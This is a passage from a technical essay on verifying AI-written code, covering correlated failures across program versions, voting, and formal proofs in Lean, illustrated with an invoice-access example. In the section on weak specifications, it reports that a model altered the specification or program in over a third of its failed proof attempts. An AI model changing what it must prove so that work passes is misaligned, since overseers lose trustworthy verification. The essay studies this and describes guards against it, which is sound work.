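| Variance of difficulty | 0.01 × 0.5² − 0.005² | 0.2475% |
| Actual shared failure | 0.0025% + 0.2475% | 0.25% |

The two versions fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts, even though neither author influenced the other. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the difficult 1%, and the second version fails on half of those.

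The same reasoning gives the effect of a vote on any one input. With three versions, the majority is wrong with probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³

If 10% of versions fail on the input, a vote among three reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 2.8%. If 90% fail, the vote raises it from 90% to 97.2%. Voting therefore makes rare mistakes less likely to prevail and common ones more likely. If nine in ten models, given the employee's original request, would write an invoice function without an ownership check, the employee would be slightly better off with one randomly chosen program than with a vote.

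### When a different method helps

Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to versions that come from different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). The methods might be two programming languages, two ways of testing or, today, two models. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the chance that a version from method A and a version from method B both fail is

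P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose that method B's versions fail half the time on a different 1% of inputs. The two versions then never fail together, whereas versions that failed independently sometimes would.

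The formula also applies to a program and its checker. Let θ_A be the chance that the program is wrong on an input, and θ_B the chance that the checker would accept a wrong answer there. An error gets through only if both happen, so more errors get through when the checker is weak on inputs where the program is likely to be wrong. This often happens when a model writes tests after reading faulty code, since the model tends to copy the error into the expected result.

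In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) apply the same mathematics to several checks on one program. In an invented example, half of a program's faults are slips in the code and half are missing business rules. Check A is a model's review, and check B is a conversation with the accounts department about what the program should do.

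| Checks used | Slips missed | Missing rules missed | All faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| B once | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A twice | 4% | 64% | 34% |
| A and B | 16% | 16% | 16% |

If the checks were independent, the expected figure for either pair would be 25%. Repeating the review does worse, because most faults that survive the first review are of a kind the second will also miss. Adding the conversation does better, even though the conversation alone is no more effective than the review alone.

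If one of two very different methods is much less reliable, the pair can do worse than two similar methods. Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can even reduce reliability when three programs vote. In practice, nobody knows how difficult each input is for a new program, so nobody can calculate the covariance in advance. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming it is negative for a real system.

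Keeping programmers apart also has a disadvantage. Airbus used independently written software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirements. This is a good argument for small projects too. Letting the accounts department talk to whoever is writing the invoice function will probably expose more unstated assumptions than having a second version written in isolation.

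### Whether models from different companies err alike

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and from three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared where the others failed.

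If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are independent, they should share F₁ × F₂ ÷ T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should share an average of 0.9 failures. On an average problem, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected under independence. For boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% of pairs did.

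Part of this excess can be explained without any similarity between the models. The prediction treats all tests as equally difficult, and Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that uneven difficulty alone makes programs fail together more often than predicted. Nogueira and colleagues reduced the problem by analysing boundary cases separately, but difficulty can still vary among the boundary cases and among the remaining tests.

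The effect on voting is easier to interpret. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. This table shows how much of the improvement available under independence the votes among three achieved:

| What the three programs had in common | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 41% | 44% |

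Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt made little difference, even though one of the prompts asked for an unconventional solution. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair. The study did not include the leading models of 2026, so these results may not apply to them.

Programs can also fail on different inputs for the same reason. In one problem, programs had to decide whether values on a grid were connected. There, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

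*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but the more accurate models tended to share them even across companies. As a result, a model that graded another's answers overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

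Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether they go wrong in the same places. Some questions may also have an incorrect official answer, so that accurate models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives such flaws as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers, but it compared them on only 46 questions, too few to be conclusive.

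A model makes an unstated assumption when a request leaves several readings open and it picks one. Models from different companies may well pick the same one. They can also lack the same knowledge, as when all the tools in Zietsman's panel missed the same medical coding rule.

### Voting or asking about the disagreement

Someone checking generated code usually learns more from a disagreement between versions than from a majority vote. Suppose five models write the invoice function from the employee's original request. Four versions give any invoice to anyone, and the fifth checks who owns it. If the employee takes a vote, customer 12 gets invoice 500, and the only output that revealed the unstated assumption is discarded. If the employee instead looks at an input on which the versions differ, they see this case and realise that the fifth version is right.

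The employee needs to see the input and the competing outputs, then check whether the specification determines which output is correct. If it does, at least one version has a bug. If it doesn't, the employee has found a missing requirement and should write it down, even if the version they planned to use already behaves correctly. TiCoder and CONTRA similarly use disagreements between candidate programs to decide what to ask the user.

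Some disagreements, such as differences in the wording of a refusal, don't matter. Rounding can also produce thousands of trivial differences in numerical programs, so Knight and Leveson gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers. An employee can have a model group the disagreements by likely cause, as long as it shows an example from every group and doesn't dismiss any as unimportant.

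The number of versions needed depends on how common the minority behaviour is. If a share q of generated programs would include the ownership check, the chance that n separately generated versions disagree about it is

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 10%, five versions disagree 41% of the time and 20 versions 88% of the time. With q at 1%, even 20 versions disagree only 18% of the time. If no model would include the check, q is zero and generating more versions won't help. Haing and colleagues' experiment showed that this is a realistic possibility. It makes sense to generate a few versions with each of several models, since Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that changing the model has more effect than rewording the prompt.

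Agreement is much weaker evidence. Engineers used to argue that having two versions would make testing easy, because they could run both on a huge number of inputs and accept every output on which the two agreed, without working out the correct outputs. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had done this, so they could have missed any mistake common to both versions. Similarly, any two of the coding agents' programs with the circle mistake would have agreed with each other on those conditions, and only comparison with the reference program revealed the mistake.

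All the versions also come from the same request. If it leaves something out, every model has to fill the same gap, and they may all fill it in the most common way. One remedy is to vary the request as well. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person had written them all, so they differed only in form. The employee would have the same problem if they reworded their own request three times. It would be better to have a colleague in the accounts department describe the function without seeing the employee's request, and give each description to a model separately.

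The resulting programs are likely to differ where the two people's assumptions differ. If only the colleague mentions parent companies, one program will give customer 30 its subsidiary's invoice and the other will probably refuse. Shape of Code observes that people often blame mistakes that programs have in common on the shared specification, but knows of no published study that has tested this, so the benefit of separate requests is uncertain. Comparing outputs also won't reveal a wrong assumption that both people make. If both assume that only the customer knows the password, every version will give the firm's invoices to the bookkeeper who left last year.

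## Proving generated code correct against a specification

Testing programs or comparing them covers only the inputs that are tried. A proof can cover every permitted input because it is an argument about the code and doesn't depend on running it. The proof shows that the program meets a written specification, so any assumption missing from the specification is also missing from the proof.

### How a proof covers every input

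Before anyone can prove something about the invoice function, the ownership rule has to become exact. Write owner(n) for the customer that invoice n belongs to, and parent(o) for customer o's parent company, if it has one. The property is then:

*For every customer c and number n, if invoice n exists and either owner(n) = c or parent(owner(n)) = c, the function returns invoice n. Otherwise, it returns "No such invoice".*

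The employee's request allowed customers to read the invoices of their subsidiaries, but it didn't specify whether that includes a subsidiary's own subsidiaries. The property excludes them, and only the accounts department knows if that is right.

Suppose a helper function, may_read, checks the condition in the property:

```
def get_invoice(customer, number):
    if not may_read(customer, number):
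        return "No such invoice"
    return invoices[number]
```

The proof of the property has two cases for any customer and any number. If the customer may not read that invoice, the function returns the refusal, as it should. If the customer may read it, the function reaches the last line and returns the invoice. There are no other cases, so the proof covers all 10,000,000 combinations and every number that has no invoice. The same argument fails for the employee's original function, which returns an invoice where the property requires a refusal.

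A proof tool would also require the employee to show that the lookup in the last line can't fail. They would have to state that every invoice in the ownership records also appears in the invoice table, an assumption they had probably never thought about.

Loops take more work to verify because they can repeat any number of times. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses a number's digits by moving them one at a time from the end of one number to the end of another. Starting from 123, the two numbers are 123 and 0, then 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. In this example, the invariant is that moving the remaining digits across would give the expected answer. If the invariant is true at the start and each pass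 preserves it, it is true at the end, however long the number is.

Finding a proof is no longer the main obstacle to proving short programs correct. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications, programs and proofs. In May, the best of ten models proved only 14% of the given programs correct on the first attempt. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues derived from a slightly larger version of the collection, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. Their agents used a different proof language and could try repeatedly, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The programs have a median length of 33 lines.

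A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it. People still have to trust the kernel, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, the runtime (supporting code that supplies memory and reads files) and the hardware. These make up the trusted base, which people assume is correct without proof.

### The lean-zip library

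In early 2026, Claude agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The agents wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it, with little human guidance. The main theorem is

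decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte) and any compression level. In plain words, if someone compresses a file below that size and then decompresses it, they get the original back. De Moura attributes the size limit to the way the agents built the proof. In a later version, which appears in slides from Lean, the caller sets the limit.

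The theorem would also be true if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, so it isn't evidence that lean-zip compresses anything, though passing zlib's tests is. The theorem also doesn't cover data that compress never produces, such as a damaged file or one that an attacker made by hand.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to two other faults:

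- **A crash in the archive reader.** This part of lean-zip unpacks ZIP files, and no theorem covered it. It requested as much memory as a file claimed to need. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by first comparing the claim with the file's real size.
- **An overflow in Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read far more than that into them. Every version of Lean 4 had this fault at the time.

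The archive reader relied on the unstated assumption that files declare their size truthfully. The runtime relied on nobody requesting nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes.

In a Hacker News discussion titled *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), the commenter ctmnt objected that the post's author had found no errors in the proven code. The post acknowledges this and places the two faults it reports outside what the proofs cover. Its author considers the lack of memory errors the remarkable result, and concludes that verification depends on the questions people think to ask and the foundations they choose to trust.

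The objection is right about the proof, but anyone who unpacks a file with lean-zip also uses the archive reader and the runtime, and can't tell from the word "verified" where the proved part ends. The clean result for the proved code is also only partly due to the theorems. Claude, which had not seen the theorems, credited Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors in any Lean program.

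De Moura argues that tests find nothing when they share a wrong assumption with the code, while writing a proof forces people to state every assumption. This is true only of assumptions the proof needs, such as the one about the two invoice tables. Nobody had to state an assumption about the size of archives, because no theorem depended on it.

### Earlier studies of verified software

CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program. "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), by Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues, describes testing CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs and reports more than 325 bugs across all of them. CompCert's wrong translations came from parts that the proof didn't cover at the time. After its developers fixed those, about six years of processor time produced no more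 wrong translations. Another kind of fault arose from an assumption about CompCert's environment. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format, because its developers relied on the next tool in the chain to reject such numbers.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers in "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions about the trusted base, mostly where proved code met unproved code. The researchers built a toolkit for testing those boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A team that has proved part of a program should therefore concentrate its remaining tests at those boundaries.

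### Errors in the checker

In September 2026, Lean accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof is enormous. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how it worked:

1. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If someone asked for one byte at an astronomically distant position, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original.
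2. Lean's ordinary evaluator proved that the piece was empty.
3. A command called native_decide, which runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a fact, proved that the same piece was not empty.
4. These results contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction.

The kernel was not at fault. Using native_decide adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean shows this when a user lists the axioms a proof depends on. Serbanuta and colleagues accept only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, so they would have rejected this proof. Lean's developers corrected the mismatch five days after the report.

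Other faults that year did affect the kernel. In July, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean (2026) traces to an incomplete check on certain type definitions. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's separately written checker, because of an unrelated fault there. In August, Lean (2026) fixed another kernel fault and reported that nanoda had accepted the resulting false proof too. The same update fixed a memory fault in the runtime that an attacker could have developed into a false proof, so runtime faults can also affect the kernel. A second checker is still worth running, but two checkers can fail on the same input, just as two programs can.

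People had to construct these false proofs deliberately, or with a model's help, so an honest proof is unlikely to run into such a fault. According to Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), checker errors are much rarer than the other ways verified code fails. This is probably still true despite the faults of 2026. The newsletter's main example is a function that pads a text to a given width. Several people have proved versions of it correct, and their proofs are valid, but they concern the number of characters when the property that matters is the width on the screen. A letter with accents can count as several characters, so the padded text can come out too short.

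### Checking the specification

A specification therefore needs its own tests. One test is to collect some wrong programs and prove that the specification excludes each of them. A single input on which a program violates the specification, such as customer 12 and invoice 500 for the employee's original function, is enough to prove this. A tool's failure to prove the program correct is not enough, because the tool may have stopped before reaching an answer.

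Consider three specifications for the invoice function:

- **Number only:** any invoice the function returns has the requested number.
- **No leaks:** the same, and the customer may read that invoice.
- **Full:** the complete ownership property.

| Program | Number only | No leaks | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every invoice to everyone | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Lets subsidiaries read their parent's invoices | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
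| Refuses parent companies their subsidiaries' invoices | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Refuses everyone | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Follows the ownership property | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

This check depends on someone thinking of the wrong programs. If nobody remembers parent companies, the third program looks correct.

Running the specification on examples takes less imagination, because a machine can produce many wrong outputs. Xie and colleagues built a tool that turns a postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result, into a program that accepts or rejects outputs. As in Lahiri's check, they ran it on correct and deliberately wrong outputs. One specification wrongly accepted −9 and −8 for a problem that asked for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number was absent.

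A coding agent had drafted most of these specifications, and experts had already corrected 45. The tool then found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong output. It could not convert another 152, some of which covered an unlimited number of values, and people found that 13 of those were also incomplete. In all, at least 73 of the 1,006 postconditions (7%) were still too weak after the experts' first review.

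Mutation testing can also check specifications. If an altered program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Inspecting some of the altered programs that still passed exposed five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. For the invoice function, deleting the call to may_read should make verification fail. If it doesn't, the specification doesn't require the check. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that altering outputs can cause false alarms when a problem has several right answers, because the change may turn one right answer into another.

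Deleting clauses from the specification one at a time is also useful. If the remaining clauses still exclude every wrong program in the collection, either the deleted clause was unnecessary or the collection needs another wrong program.

Finally, someone else can restate the specification. The accounts department may not read logical notation, but a model that hasn't seen the employee's request can translate the specification into ordinary language. A colleague can then say what should happen in particular cases, and the employee can compare the answers with what they meant. In VeriContest, two reviewers judged each of the 152 postconditions that the tool couldn't run. They disagreed about 21 and, after discussion, found ten of them incomplete. In another disagreement, over a problem about using up slices of tomato and cheese, the specification let a program report no solution when one existed.

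### How often models write weak specifications

Published verification rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for generating verified programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its 1,640 programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny checked properties such as whether these programs would finish, but proved nothing general about their answers. The result shows that a high verification rate can mean little, but it doesn't show how well the model can write specifications, because the system's instructions included an example without a postcondition and the model followed it.

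Vempaty and colleagues' system required every proved component to refer to a separate specification, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on problems from VeriContest. Only 535 of the 1,545 VeriContest programs, about a third, passed both the hidden tests and Xie and colleagues' checks on the specification. Weak specifications don't explain all of these failures, since a program can also fail because of an error in translation or in the tests, and a specification can fail because it is too strict.

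When Xie and colleagues asked models to write specifications from problem descriptions, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 57% of problems. But 72% of its failures were syntax errors, which a tool reports immediately. Only about 12% of all its attempts were syntactically valid but wrong, and so could mislead someone.

When the model also sees the code, it may copy the code's errors into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program without revealing whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and should have failed verification against a faithful specification. Some passed because the specification was too weak to exclude the error, and others because the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification. More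 elaborate prompting didn't fully solve either problem. For the employee's original function, a weak specification might require only that the answer be an invoice or a refusal, while one copied from the code might require the function to return the requested invoice to whoever asks. As with expected results in tests, it is safer to derive the specification from the request before showing the model any code.

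A model may also change what it is supposed to prove. In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 altered the specification or the program in 36% of its failed proof attempts. *Spec-Harness* (2026) criticises earlier methods for not checking whether a model had changed the code to fit its specification. Serbanuta and colleagues prevented this by requiring the theorem and the surrounding code to stay byte-for-byte identical. The employee can do the same by keeping a copy of both and comparing them with what the agent returns.

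### An assumption outside the ownership proof

Suppose the employee proves the full ownership property and the specification passes all these checks. The proof covers every customer number the website passes to the function, but only on the assumption that the number belongs to the person who logged in. If the website reads the number from the web address, customer 13 can log in, change 13 to 12 in the address, and ask for invoice 117. The function receives 12 as the customer number, so it correctly returns customer 12's invoice, which the website then shows to customer 13.

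This is another fault at the boundary between proved and unproved code. The employee can look for it by logging in as customer 13, editing the address and seeing what comes back.
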